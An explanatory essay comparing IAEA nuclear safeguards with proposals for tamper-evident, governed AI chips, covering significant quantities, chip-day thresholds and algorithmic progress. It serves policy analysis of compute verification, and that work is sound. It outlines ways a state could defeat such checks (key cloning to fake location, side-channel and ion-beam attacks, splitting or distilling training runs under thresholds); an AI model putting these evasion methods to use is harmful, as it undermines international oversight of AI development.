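# Nuclear safeguards goals as a model for securing AI chips against states

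## What nuclear safeguards promise and why they are proposed for AI chips

Nuclear safeguards are the technical measures that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses to check whether states keep their promises about nuclear material. Most states have promised to use uranium and plutonium only for peaceful purposes. Inspectors measure, seal and film the material, then return to check that it is still there. They cannot stop a government from taking it, but they have a good chance of finding out soon enough for other governments to act. The hope is that a government that knows this will leave the material alone. Since 2024, researchers have proposed a similar standard for the specialised chips that train artificial intelligence (AI) systems, because a state that holds such a chip can probably break whatever protection the manufacturer built into it.

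The IAEA was established in 1957, when its Statute entered into force. The Statute charges the Agency with spreading the peaceful use of atomic energy and ensuring, "so far as it is able", that its own assistance is not used for military purposes. Most of today's safeguards rest on the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), in force since March 1970. The *Safeguards Glossary* (IAEA, 2022) lists five parties to the Treaty as nuclear-weapon states because they had built and exploded a nuclear device before 1967: China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. Every other party gives up nuclear weapons and agrees to accept safeguards, but keeps its right to peaceful nuclear energy.

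A state carries out that undertaking by concluding a comprehensive safeguards agreement with the Agency. The template for these agreements is the IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972), known by its document number, INFCIRC/153. Under such an agreement, the state accepts safeguards on all nuclear material in all its peaceful nuclear activities, whether on its own territory or under its control elsewhere, including material that it should have declared but did not. The five nuclear-weapon states have no such duty, but each has voluntarily offered some civilian material or facilities, from which the Agency can select what to safeguard.

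Nuclear safeguards treat the state itself as the suspect. The state owns or licenses the plant, employs or regulates the people who keep its records, and controls access to it. A thief who steals plutonium from a laboratory is a matter for the police.

### Accounting, containment and surveillance, inspection

The basic safeguards measure is accounting for nuclear material, with containment and surveillance as important complements, according to the trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International. IAEA training slides say that the state first fills in a questionnaire on each facility's design, and the IAEA works out how someone could divert material from the facility. The IAEA then defines zones, called material balance areas, and the points at which to measure what enters, leaves and remains. The state and the IAEA write the result into an attachment to their agreement.

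A fuel plant that starts the year with 500 kilograms of uranium, receives 200 and ships 150 should end the year with 550. If a stocktaking finds 548, someone may have removed two kilograms, but the scales may also be slightly off, or residue may be sitting in the pipes. Specialists call the gap "material unaccounted for", and a plant that handles powders and liquids will nearly always have one. No one can tell from the accounts alone which explanation is right.

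Measuring all the material again at each visit would take too long, so inspectors also rely on containment and surveillance. Containment means the walls, tanks and casks around the material, which inspectors close with seals. A seal is a tamper-indicating device, which shows whether someone has opened a closure but does not prevent them from opening it. Surveillance mostly means cameras. If the seal is intact and the recording shows no movement, the inspector can treat the previous measurement as still valid. This unbroken assurance is called continuity of knowledge, and once it lapses, the inspector has to measure again.

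Inspectors check whether the paperwork matches what is physically in the plant. They compare the plant's records with the state's reports, count items, measure some of them, send samples to a laboratory, check the seals and review the camera footage. They also take environmental samples, since tiny particles on a surface can show that a plant has been making something its operator never reported.

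None of the three would do much alone, because the IAEA expects a cheating state to use methods that could get past any one of them. The state could falsify its records, overstating shipments or understating receipts, so that the books balance without the missing material. Inspectors can catch this by measuring the material on site. The state could fill the gap with dummy fuel assemblies, which inspectors would detect only if they measured the assemblies as well as counting them. It could borrow material from another of its plants during the visit and return it afterwards, which a seal or camera at the lending plant would reveal. It could also tamper with the seals and cameras, or delay inspectors at the door. The state may well succeed in moving the material by any of these methods, but inspectors aim to ensure that it can't do so without a substantial risk of leaving evidence for them to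 find.

### The objective and its four numbers

Paragraph 28 of INFCIRC/153 sets out the objective of nuclear safeguards, which has two parts. The first is the "timely detection of diversion of significant quantities of nuclear material" to weapons, other explosive devices or "purposes unknown". The second is "deterrence of such diversion by the risk of early detection". *Adequacy of IAEA’s Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* (Cochran, 2005), a critical review of the system, quotes the paragraph in full.

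Nearly every phrase in the objective limits the promise. Diversion means moving safeguarded material to a forbidden or unknown use, so the Agency can object once material has left peaceful use for an unknown purpose, without having to find a bomb workshop. "Significant quantities" excludes the loss of a few grams. "Timely" ties detection to a deadline, though the paragraph itself sets no date. The objective relies on the risk of exposure to restrain the state and does not mention "prevention". That risk depends on whether inspectors notice the diversion.

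The IAEA concedes in its glossary that it is "not possible to provide absolute assurance". It seeks credible assurance instead and reports its conclusions about each state once a year. Measurement error is one reason for this limit. Another is that inspectors cannot search an entire country for what a state may have hidden. Carlson, a former chairman of the advisory group described below, observes in *SAGSI* that a conclusion about the absence of undeclared activities can never be as definitive as one about a finite, declared stock.

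An objective in these words gives an inspector no working instructions. How much is significant? How late is too late? The task of answering fell to the Standing Advisory Group on Safeguards Implementation (SAGSI), which the IAEA's Director General set up in 1975. It began with ten experts from member states, who serve as individuals although their governments consent to the appointment. After several years' work on the problem, as Cochran recounts, the group identified four quantities that someone had to fix:

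- the significant quantity, which is the approximate amount of nuclear material from which the making of a nuclear explosive cannot be excluded (for plutonium, eight kilograms);
- the detection time, which limits how long a diversion may go unnoticed;
- the detection probability, which is the chance that the inspector's activities reveal a diversion of a given size, if one has happened;
- the false alarm probability, which is the chance that the same activities signal a diversion when none has happened.

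Paragraph 28 has no phrase for the false alarm probability, which is easy to underrate. An inspector who accused every plant of theft every year would detect every diversion, but the accusations would not help anyone tell which plants had diverted material. A detection probability is therefore meaningful only alongside the rate of false accusations that comes with it. In the fuel plant with two missing kilograms, a lower alarm threshold would lead inspectors to catch more thefts but also to accuse more honest operators with imperfect scales. Choosing the threshold is partly a political decision, because the accused party is a government.

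SAGSI submitted its values in 1977 as provisional guidelines for planning inspections and judging the results. The Agency accepted them on those terms, not as requirements, so they can be wrong or out of date without anyone having broken a rule.

The four numbers describe detection, which is only half of the objective. The other half is deterrence, and the IAEA calls its level "essentially non-quantifiable", adding only that one may expect more of it as detection improves. That expectation seems reasonable. But under safeguards, or any scheme modelled on them, a detection probability of, say, 90 per cent does not establish whether a particular government will be deterred, because that also depends on what the government stands to gain and what others would do to it afterwards.

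### What a governed accelerator is

Training a large AI model takes an enormous number of arithmetic operations, which run on thousands of accelerators, the chips designed for that arithmetic. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O’Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) explains why people who want to regulate AI focus on these chips. Chips are physical goods that can be counted, as plutonium can, whereas data and algorithms can be copied and sent anywhere. A few companies design and make nearly all the advanced chips, and the largest developers gather them in clusters that can exceed 100,000.

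The European Union's AI Act already puts extra duties on general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 operations. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, a survey of twenty proposed mechanisms, points out that the European, American and British approaches have all relied on figures developers report themselves, without an independent technical check. Rival states would have little reason to trust each other's self-reported figures.

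A governed accelerator is an AI chip with built-in or attached mechanisms that report or limit its use. Four functions recur in designers' proposals.

The simplest mechanism is metering. A counter on the chip records clock cycles, arithmetic operations or some other measure of work, and the chip signs the reading with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the reading came from that chip and was not altered in transit. Nvidia's H100, a common accelerator for AI training, already has counters for several of these quantities. But Ansari considers them the weakest available starting point against a determined adversary, because engineers made them for debugging and anyone who controls the firmware, the chip's low-level software, can access them.

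Attestation is a signed statement by the chip about its own condition or its workload, such as that it is running approved firmware or that a training run stayed under a limit. It relies on secret keys that the manufacturer fuses into the silicon and on a start-up check that rejects unsigned firmware. In *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees Part III*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) extend this idea with a separate "guarantee processor" on the device that makes verifiable claims about the AI chip's past and future behaviour. They think its most distinctive advantages are in agreements between states.

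With licensing, a chip works fully only while it holds a valid permit. O'Gara and colleagues compare the permit to a temporary password that unlocks a set amount of computing. When the chip has used up that amount, it shuts down or slows drastically until the issuing authority provides a new permit. Each permit carries the issuer's signature to prevent forgery, a number that increases with each issue to prevent reuse, and the identity of a single chip to prevent owners from using it on others.

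In location reporting, a server at a known place sends the chip a challenge, the chip returns a signed answer, and the server times the round trip. Because no signal travels faster than light, the round-trip time limits how far away the chip can be, and several servers together can narrow its position to a region. An owner gains little by delaying the answers, because a regulator can assume that any chip it cannot locate is somewhere prohibited.

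Not all of this exists yet. In April 2026 Ansari judged that physical inspection of data centres could begin at once and that software location checks were achievable in the near term, but that metering and hardware-enforced licensing still needed research. Ansari cites an estimate that development by leading chip firms would take 18 months to four years, and that it would take another four years to get enough of the new chips into use.

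All four functions share a weakness because each depends on something inside the chip that the owner must not be able to access: a key, a counter, or logic that blocks operation. O'Gara and colleagues give the example of an owner who reads out the private key and loads it onto another chip. The second chip can then answer every challenge from a permitted country while the original runs elsewhere, so the reported location is false even though the cryptography is sound.

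### Why a state is a harder opponent than a firm

Much of the work on chip security aims to protect the user by keeping outsiders from stealing data or taking over the machine. With a governed accelerator, O'Gara and colleagues note, the attacker may be the person who has the chip. Protections on existing chips suit a cloud data centre, where the owner of the building wants the security to work and customers connect remotely. They offer much less protection against someone with a microscope, a drill and plenty of time.

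A regulator can still fine a firm in that position, a court can order a search of its premises, the manufacturer can refuse to sell to it again, and its employees can report it to the authorities. So a protection on the firm's chips only has to make cheating less attractive than complying, and the law already provides much of the deterrent.

A state that cheats on an agreement with other states has little to fear from its own courts. It can classify the work and prosecute employees who disclose it. It can fund a laboratory solely to take apart one model of chip, and spread the cost over every chip of that model it owns. It has influence over the internet providers on its territory, whose help would make it easier to fool a location check that relies on timing. It can also refuse to let foreign inspectors in. A state has more to gain from cheating, too. A firm evades a reporting rule to save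 money or trouble, whereas a government might expect a military advantage from a model trained in secret. O'Gara and colleagues expect hardware mechanisms to be most valuable where nobody can trust legal remedies, which is also where the attacker is strongest.

One response is to build a tamper-proof chip, meaning one in which interference either fails or destroys the function the attacker wants. Some designs aim for this with an enclosure that wipes its secrets or blows microscopic fuses when it senses an intrusion. But Ansari reports that the designers of one such scheme concede that early versions may have to compromise on security and that reaching a high physical standard could take several years. It is also unclear how anyone could show that a device will withstand every method a state laboratory might invent, and the IAEA does not claim that its seals would.

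### The proposal to settle for evidence

The alternative is a tamper-evident device, built so that interference leaves evidence an inspector can find later. Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers argued for this approach in *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank in Washington. They distinguish three settings by how much an attacker will spend and how much the attacker minds being caught. In a minimally adversarial setting, attackers spend little and are very averse to being caught. In a covertly adversarial setting, they will spend substantial sums but still want to avoid being caught. In an openly adversarial setting, they will spend very large sums and do not care whether they are caught.

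The report proposes a rollout in stages. In the short term, firmware updates could give exported chips an early form of operating licence. The next step is to make the chips tamper-evident, which Aarne, Fist and Withers rate as relatively feasible. They suggest that this could be enough where "occasional physical inspections of the hardware are possible". Later generations of chips would move towards full tamper-proofing, which would make inspections less necessary. Relying on tamper evidence comes with conditions, as CNAS also calls for a way to track who owns the chips and for some form of inspection. The report's summary mentions the IAEA chiefly as an example of a slow and complex structure, with limitations that on-chip mechanisms might help policymakers avoid. Only later work borrowed explicitly from safeguards.

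Tamper evidence can work in only some of these settings, because it deters only a party that minds being discovered. It can deter a minimally adversarial firm or a covertly adversarial state, but not an openly adversarial state, which by definition no longer cares about discovery. Nuclear safeguards have the same limit and are most useful while a government still wants to be thought compliant. A state may also move from one setting to another, perhaps quickly, in a crisis or once it believes it is close to its goal.

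Ansari sorts attackers by who they are and what equipment they have. The lowest tier is commercial actors, who mostly look for logical flaws, such as weakly protected firmware, a mistake in the licence check, or a way to disguise a training run as another kind of computing. Existing techniques can in principle deal with these. The next tier is well-resourced non-state groups that operate where the authorities leave them alone. They can buy tools that infer a secret key from tiny variations in a chip's power consumption, or that disturb its voltage at the right instant so that a check gives the wrong result. The top tier is states, whose laboratories can strip a chip of its packaging, probe its internal wiring, and re-route individual circuits with a focused ion beam.

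Ansari claims that these last techniques "do not scale", and the rest of the argument depends on this. Opening and editing one chip is a laboratory project, but Ansari judges that doing it to thousands is economically implausible even for a highly capable state. Ansari gives no cost per chip to support this judgement, and considers one exception to it the more serious threat from states. A backdoor inserted at the design, packaging or manufacturing stage would spread through a whole production run without anyone having to open a chip.

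Ansari uses the tiers to set a different standard for each kind of opponent. Against firms and non-state groups, protection should make cheating cost more than compliance. Against states, it should make an attack detectable through inspection, cross-sections of sample chips, or inconsistencies in a chip register. Ansari argues that the closest model is the IAEA's, and that a state that attacks its own chips should leave evidence that someone can find later.

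The proposal depends on both classifications. Ansari's tiers describe what an attacker is able to do, while the settings in the CNAS report describe what an attacker is willing to be seen doing. The proposal is suited to an opponent that has a state's laboratories but fears being caught. The recommendation would change if either condition were different, since less protection is needed against a cautious firm, and evidence of cheating will not restrain a state that is willing to cheat openly.

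### The argument, premise by premise

Neither work sets the reasoning out as a numbered argument. Put together from both, it runs as follows.

1. A state that possesses governed accelerators can break the protection on a single chip if it tries hard enough.
2. Physical attacks do not scale cheaply. The state would have to attack many chips to gain anything important, and the cost and labour grow with the number.
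3. The attacks leave evidence, on the chip or its enclosure, or in records that no longer match.
4. Someone whom the state does not control can look for that evidence, with access to the right chips and the skill to recognise what they find.
5. Detection comes in time, before the state has obtained what it broke the chips to get.
6. The response to detection costs the state more than it gains from cheating.

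If all six hold and the state knows it, the state has good reason to leave the chips alone even though it could break them, so tamper-proof hardware is unnecessary.

The premise that a state can break single chips is the reason for giving up on tamper-proofing, and if it were false, the problem would be easier. The conclusion depends on the other five premises, and a failure in any one of them can undo it. Perfect evidence is useless if no inspector may enter the building. An inspector who finds the evidence a month after the forbidden training run has ended is too late, since the finished model is a file that the state can copy and hide. And if prompt discovery leads to nothing worse than a statement of concern, the state may willingly accept that consequence.

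The premises also differ in kind. Engineers with chips and tools can investigate whether attacks are expensive and whether they leave marks, but access and punishment depend on politics and cannot be supplied by chip designers. Bytchkov and Carlson (2024) divide safeguards into three components: the undertakings that states give, the objectives and the means of reaching them, and the resulting findings and conclusions. Work on governed accelerators has so far concentrated on the means. On undertakings, Ansari describes the international proposals on computing as still conceptual or in early negotiation. The IAEA therefore has a right to inspect by treaty and agreement that, for chips, is still only assumed.

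Timing falls in between. It depends on how fast a state can turn stolen computing into a useful model and on how often inspectors come. Each of the six premises needs to be tested on its own evidence, and the nuclear record offers a comparison for several. All six concern chips that somebody has counted, and a state with enough undeclared chips would not need to break the security of declared ones.

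## How much diversion must be caught

The IAEA plans its inspections around the loss of one significant quantity of nuclear material. The value is larger for materials that need more processing before they can go into a weapon. The IAEA glossary gives the values in use:

| Material | Significant quantity |
|---|---|
| Plutonium (less than 80% plutonium-238) | 8 kg |
| Uranium-233 | 8 kg |
| High enriched uranium (20% uranium-235 or more) | 25 kg of uranium-235 |
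| Low enriched, natural and depleted uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 (or 10 tonnes of natural or 20 tonnes of depleted uranium) |
| Thorium | 20 tonnes |

Most uranium bomb designs rely on the isotope uranium-235, which makes up about 0.7 per cent of natural uranium. Enrichment raises that share. The IAEA classes plutonium, uranium-233 and high enriched uranium as "direct use" materials because a state could make weapon parts from them without further enrichment. Low enriched uranium and thorium are "indirect use" materials, which a state would first have to enrich or irradiate in a reactor. A significant quantity of enriched uranium counts only the uranium-235, so at 20 per cent enrichment the material weighs 125 kilograms in total.

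A significant quantity differs from a critical mass, which is the smallest amount of material that will sustain a chain reaction. The critical mass depends on the material's shape, density and enrichment, and on what surrounds it. Arms Control Wonk (2012), a nuclear policy blog, gives figures for uranium inside five centimetres of beryllium, which reflects neutrons back into the metal. The critical mass is about 400 kilograms at 20 per cent enrichment and 28 kilograms at 90 per cent. At 20 per cent enrichment, 125 kilograms of uranium is a significant quantity but less than a third of a critical mass in that arrangement. It still matters to an inspector because the state could enrich it further.

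The values also allow for waste. Converting plutonium to metal, casting it and machining it all leave some as scrap and residue. The Nagasaki bomb contained 6.1 kilograms of plutonium, so a state that started with 8 kilograms could lose nearly a quarter of it and still have as much as that bomb contained.

The significant quantity determines how much work inspectors do at a plant. They have to check enough to conclude that nobody diverted a significant quantity or more over the material balance period, the interval between stocktakings. Heinonen (2017), a former head of IAEA safeguards, says this period is usually a year and that in practice the Agency gives the quantity part of its inspection goal more weight than timeliness. The goal covers both taking a significant quantity at once and taking small amounts that add up to one over the year, which the IAEA calls protracted diversion. If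 the significant quantity were smaller, inspectors would have to detect smaller losses, so they would need to measure more items, or measure more accurately or more often.

### The case for much lower values

In August 1994 the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an American environmental group, asked the IAEA to cut its direct-use values to about an eighth. Cochran and Paine (1995) set out the technical case in *The Amount of Plutonium and Highly-Enriched Uranium*, proposing one kilogram for plutonium and uranium-233 and three kilograms for uranium-235 in high enriched uranium.

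They start from the Nagasaki bomb, which exploded with the force of 20 kilotons (20,000 tons) of conventional explosive. With three kilograms of plutonium and the same degree of compression, they calculate, it would still have yielded about one kiloton, enough to cause severe blast damage across some 40 city blocks. A more skilled designer can compress the metal further and use even less. Their estimates, in kilograms, cover three levels of technical skill:

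| Yield | Plutonium, low skill | Plutonium, medium | Plutonium, high | Enriched uranium, low skill | Enriched uranium, medium | Enriched uranium, high |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 kiloton | 3 | 1.5 | 1 | 8 | 4 | 2.5 |
| 5 kilotons | 4 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 11 | 6 | 3.5 |
| 10 kilotons | 5 | 3 | 2 | 13 | 7 | 4 |
| 20 kilotons | 6 | 3.5 | 3 | 16 | 9 | 5 |

Every plutonium figure is below eight kilograms and every uranium figure is below 25 kilograms. Weapon tests provide some support for the low figures. In 1951 the United States exploded one device with about one to two kilograms of plutonium and another with about five to six kilograms of highly enriched uranium, and each yielded about a kiloton. Cochran and Paine argue that the IAEA should assume a state can do better than the designers of 1945, because so much design information has become public since then.

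They also object to how the IAEA derives its threshold from the amount of material one weapon needs. A state can take material from several plants, so they think the threshold should be well below that amount. The allowance for losses instead raises the threshold, which they call imprudent because a state could recover much of the "lost" material.

The choice of threshold affects how soon a plant might have to shut down for cleaning. For example, a small fuel plant handles 700 kilograms of plutonium a year, of which about 15 kilograms fail to come out in the finished fuel. The operator says that this plutonium is stuck in the equipment. If the operator can measure the residue to within 10 per cent, the uncertainty after five years is 7.5 kilograms on a residue of 75, just under the IAEA's threshold of eight kilograms. With a one-kilogram threshold, the uncertainty would exceed the limit within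 the first year, and the IAEA would have to ask the plant to shut down and clean out its equipment.

Cochran later pointed out an oddity at the boundary between low and high enriched uranium. A stock of 375 kilograms enriched to 20 per cent contains 75 kilograms of uranium-235, which is one significant quantity if the stock is counted as low enriched. Further enrichment would turn it into about 80 kilograms of weapon-grade uranium, which is three significant quantities of high enriched uranium. A state with uranium enriched to just under 20 per cent can therefore hold what the IAEA itself counts as material for three weapons before it reaches the amount that inspections aim to catch.

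### What the defenders say

The IAEA hardly disputed the physics in its replies, which Cochran and Paine reprint. Bruno Pellaud, then head of safeguards, wrote that the Agency had reviewed the values repeatedly, each time considering the mass and composition of the material, the availability of weapons technology and the cost of safeguards, and had found too little reason for a change. David Kyd, a spokesman, told the *Wall Street Journal* that the Agency had known for some time that its estimates were too high, but that member states set the benchmarks and preferred them partly because of cost. He thought lower values could easily double the $68 million that the Agency spent on inspections each year.

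Some weapon designers also disagreed with the NRDC. Carson Mark, who had led weapon design at Los Alamos, accepted that sophisticated designers could build a weapon with less material, but doubted that terrorists could, and called a lower standard a "self-deluding mistake". His point about terrorists is a weak reply on safeguards, which are meant to detect diversion by states. Richard Garwin, a physicist who had long advised the American government, took a middle position, wanting the plutonium value cut to four kilograms or somewhat less.

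Pellaud also argued that inspectors have some chance of noticing a diversion of any size, even one below the significant quantity, and that the chance rises with the amount diverted. This is a fair point against reading eight kilograms as a permitted loss. The argument would be more reassuring if the Agency said how large the chance is at two or three kilograms.

The values have not changed since. Moore (2025), in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, warns against treating them as the minimum needed for a bomb, since they are inputs to inspection planning. The US Department of Energy uses four kilograms for plutonium because it makes different assumptions about the adversary. Moore estimates that if the IAEA also used four kilograms, it would have to inspect about twice as often, which makes any change politically charged because the agency is chronically underfunded. Moore accepts that the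 system arguably has a hole if a state can divert enough material for a weapon while staying below the current values. The significant quantity is therefore both a technical estimate and a decision about how much inspection governments will fund.

### From kilograms to chip-days

A state can stockpile diverted plutonium, adding what it removes today to what it removes later. A chip, however, contributes to a training run only through the work it does over time. A state could divert chips for three months, train a model, and return every chip before the next inventory, so an inspector who only counted chips would find none missing.

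The amount to measure is therefore the number of chips multiplied by their speed and by the time they run. For example, a declared site might have 100,000 accelerators, each sustaining 4×10^14 operations per second, under an agreement that forbids any training run of 10^25 operations. Each accelerator performs about 3.5×10^19 operations a day, so the forbidden run would take about 290,000 chip-days (a chip-day is one accelerator running for one day).

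The state could complete the forbidden run in about 96 days with 3,000 chips, 3 per cent of the site, or sooner if it diverted more. It could also imitate protracted diversion by using about 800 chips for a full year. The site delivers 36.5 million chip-days a year, so the run would use less than 1 per cent of its annual capacity.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes an accounting method that suits this unit. A data centre records what its chips did, a verifier checks the records, and the operator then shows that too few unverified chip-hours remain for a violation. At the illustrative site, the verified records would have to cover more than 99 per cent of the year's computing. Scher and Thiergart warn that it would be hard to support such an argument with most ways of classifying a chip's work.

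The number of chip-days varies in direct proportion to the size of the forbidden run, and falls as chips get faster:

| Forbidden run | Illustrative chip, 4×10^14 per second | H100 with 8-bit numbers, about 10^15 per second | Hypothetical chip, 2×10^15 per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 operations | 29,000 chip-days | 12,000 | 5,800 |
| 10^25 operations | 290,000 | 120,000 | 58,000 |
| 10^26 operations | 2.9 million | 1.2 million | 580,000 |

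If the limit were 10^26 operations, the state would need to run 30,000 of the illustrative chips, nearly a third of the site's chips, for 96 days, and an inspector would have a far larger diversion to find. If the chips were five times as fast, 6,000 would be enough.

The same chip can train at different speeds. The H100's nominal speed is 9.9×10^14 operations per second with 16-bit numbers, and the illustrative chip runs at about 40 per cent of that because real training never keeps a chip fully busy. Using 8-bit numbers doubles the nominal speed, so a developer who achieves half of the doubled speed gets about 10^15 operations per second from the same H100 and needs far fewer chip-days.

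An agreement could account for differences between chips by stating its limits in a standard unit. The treaty draft published with the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* uses the "H100-equivalent", which Article II defines by nominal speed. Similarly, the IAEA counts only the uranium-235 in a container.

*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) contains the nearest existing counterpart to a significant quantity of chips. To estimate how many chips inspectors would have to examine, it assumes that a serious violation takes 10,000 to 100,000 chips for a year, or 3.65 million to 36.5 million chip-days. Even the lower figure is more than 12 times the illustrative run of 10^25 operations, so an inspectorate that planned around it would not be looking for a run that small.

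Several sites can also contribute to one training run. Scher and Thiergart expect advances in distributed training to let data centres of perhaps 5,000 chips each work together. Ansari cites a RAND model in which the developers of BLOOM, a language model that took 5.8×10^23 operations to train, could have hidden the work as 58 separate jobs of 10^22 operations each. Cochran and Paine's argument about material from several plants therefore also applies to chips. The significant quantity has to cover the whole state, and if inspectors work site by site, each site needs a smaller quantity.

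### Where legislators and treaty drafters draw the line

The 10^25 operations in the example match the threshold above which the AI Act presumes that a model has "high impact capabilities". The developer must then assess and reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents. Ansari notes that Erben and colleagues have recommended raising the threshold to 10^26. In the United States, an executive order of October 2023 required reports on computing clusters that exceeded 10^20 operations per second and had fast enough networks, until a new order revoked it in January 2025. About 100,000 H100s, the number at the illustrative site, provide 10^20 operations per second at nominal 16-bit speed.

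*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* aims to prevent superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, and sets much lower limits. The draft is presented as an illustrative example by people who are not experts in international law. Under *Article IV*, states would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and report runs between 10^22 and 10^24 in advance. The ceiling for post-training, which is further training of an existing model, would be 10^23.

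The draft would also require any connected set of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s to be in a declared and monitored facility. This limit is twice the number the book calls clearly safe, and *Article V* allows it to be lowered to eight later. The notes to that article justify the limit by calculating that 16 H100s, training with 8-bit numbers at 50% utilization, would take 7.3 days to reach 10^22 operations and two years to reach 10^24. At that rate, reaching 10^25 would take 20 years. A set of 16 cost about $500,000 in mid-2025, so few hobbyists would exceed the limit by accident, and a lower limit would be harder to enforce.

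For the illustrative chip, the limits on training convert as follows:

| Threshold | Operations | Chip-days |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed increase to the EU threshold | 10^26 | 2.9 million |
| EU AI Act, extra duties | 10^25 | 290,000 |
| Treaty draft, ban on training | 10^24 | 29,000 |
| Treaty draft, ban on post-training | 10^23 | 2,900 |
| Treaty draft, advance report | 10^22 | 290 |

The proposed higher European threshold and the threshold for the treaty draft's training ban differ by a factor of 100, whereas the NRDC and the IAEA disagreed by a factor of eight. One reason is that the rules have different purposes. The European threshold is meant to identify the most advanced models for extra scrutiny, so there is a case for raising it as the field grows. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says that the computing used for the largest training runs has grown about fivefold a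 year, and that the biggest runs have probably passed 10^26 operations. A safeguards limit has to be set at the amount of computing that could produce a dangerous model, however large other models have become.

Nobody knows that amount. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose the same 10^22 and 10^24 thresholds and say they are cautious because of this uncertainty, since setting the limit too high could be disastrous. Some models already in public use exceed the higher threshold, including DeepSeek-R1 at about 4×10^24 operations. The IAEA could start from a bomb that had exploded with a known weight of plutonium, but there is no comparable event for AI. A literal reading of the IAEA's definition, an amount from which the harm "cannot be excluded", would favour a low number, but how low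 depends on what one fears a model might do.

### A threshold that algorithms erode

The computing needed for a given AI capability keeps falling as researchers find better training methods, whereas the plutonium needed for a given explosion is the same today as in 1951, even if more people know how to use it well. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) pools several estimates of how fast the computing requirement falls. One, based on 231 language models from 2012 to 2023, is that the computing needed for a fixed level of performance halved every 8.4 months (95 per cent confidence interval 4.5 to 14.3 months). Another, for image recognition, is that it halved every nine months (interval four to 25 months).

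*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) puts many models on a common scale of capability, then looks for later models that matched earlier ones with less computing power. The reductions range from twofold to 400-fold, with a median of around tenfold a year, but the paper calls this method "quite unreliable" because it rests on few data points.

Suppose that 10^25 operations were the right limit on the day an agreement began. Two years later, a state with the same illustrative chips could train an equally capable model with far fewer than 290,000 chip-days:

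| Rate of algorithmic progress | Chip-days needed after two years |
|---|---|
| Halving every 14.3 months | 90,000 |
| Halving every 8.4 months | 40,000 |
| Halving every 4.5 months | 7,200 |
| Tenfold a year | 2,900 |

The IAEA has kept its significant quantities unchanged for decades, while critics have called them eight times too high. If the compute needed for a given capability halves every 8.4 months, the central estimate, an AI limit that was correct when set and never updated would be too high by the same factor in just over two years. Faster chips would reduce the number of chip-days further.

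These projections assume steady progress, which may be a mistake. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) finds that the gains from better algorithms depend heavily on the scale of training. At about 10^16 operations, progress over a decade might have been only 20-fold, against an earlier overall estimate of 22,000-fold. At the scale of 2023's models, 72 per cent of the measured gain (on a logarithmic scale) came from replacing an older design, the LSTM, with the Transformer, which underlies today's language models. Most of the rest came from a better balance between model size and the amount of training data. The next decade may bring no comparable change, in which case the safe limit would fall slowly. If it does bring one, the limit could drop suddenly, and inspectors might learn of the change only after someone had used it.

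The limit is also less clear because a state can start from an existing model. Ansari reports that fine-tuning, which adapts a trained model to a new purpose, typically takes less than 1 per cent of the original computing. If the original run took 10^25 operations, that is under 2,900 chip-days. In distillation, a developer trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one and gets comparable capabilities with much less computing. Pistillo and Villalobos, whom Ansari cites, describe a developer who trains a large "teacher" model above the threshold, never releases it, and distils it into a product below the threshold.

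Nuclear safeguards partly address this by setting different values for different starting points. A state with separated plutonium is closer to a bomb than one with natural uranium, so the significant quantity for plutonium is smaller. The treaty draft's lower ceiling for post-training follows the same logic. This approach works less well for distillation, because inspectors can weigh a stock of plutonium but may not know which models a state has copied or can query.

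Computing at run time is harder still to fit into this scheme. A developer can improve a finished model's answers by letting it do more computing on each question, and this computing does not count towards any training total. A training run of 10^25 operations eventually ends, but a state that runs an existing model for a forbidden purpose gains a little more each day. A limit on such use would therefore probably have to be a rate, such as the number of chips that may run unmonitored at any one time. The treaty draft's notes on chip monitoring acknowledge that it is much easier to check that nobody is creating a new AI than that an existing one is not doing dangerous work. In August 2025, the notes described the limited abilities of the models then available as somewhat reassuring, but models have improved a great deal since.

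### Whether revision can keep up

The usual reply is that thresholds can change. Article 51(3) of the AI Act provides for updates to its threshold, and the treaty draft would allow a technical secretariat to modify the limits on training. An agreement could go further and lower the limit automatically by a set fraction each year unless the parties voted otherwise. This would suit steady progress and avoid a new negotiation for each change.

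The nuclear record gives reason to doubt that they would keep to it. The IAEA kept its values partly because of cost, even though its spokesman agreed that they were too high. Moore estimates that halving the plutonium value would double the number of inspections. If the same held for chips, an inspectorate that lowered its threshold in line with the central estimate of algorithmic progress might see its workload double every 8.4 months. Automated metering could limit that increase, since a counter can report small amounts as easily as large ones, but only if inspectors can trust the counter.

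Lower limits would also affect more lawful users. Ansari cites Puri's warning that simply lowering metering thresholds to catch small but dangerous systems would disrupt much ordinary academic and commercial work. A government that accepts inspections of a few giant data centres might not accept them in every university.

To slow the erosion itself, *Article VIII* of the treaty draft would therefore restrict research that makes AI training more efficient, along with research into distributed training and better chips. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues include similar restrictions for the same reason. If the restrictions worked, the limit would hold for longer and inspectors could plan around a stable number, as the IAEA does. But a small team can develop a better algorithm and keep it secret. If a state did so, inspectors could account for every chip-day above the agreed limit and still miss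 a forbidden model trained using less computing than the limit.

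## How sure the inspector must be

Once the IAEA has set the amount of nuclear material whose loss matters, it has to decide how likely its inspectors should be to notice such a loss and how many false alarms it will accept.

Statisticians write β for the chance of missing a diversion that has happened, so the detection probability is 1 − β. They write α for the false alarm probability. As in the fuel plant with two missing kilograms, moving the alarm threshold lowers either α or β but raises the other. To lower both, the inspector must measure more accurately or gather more data.

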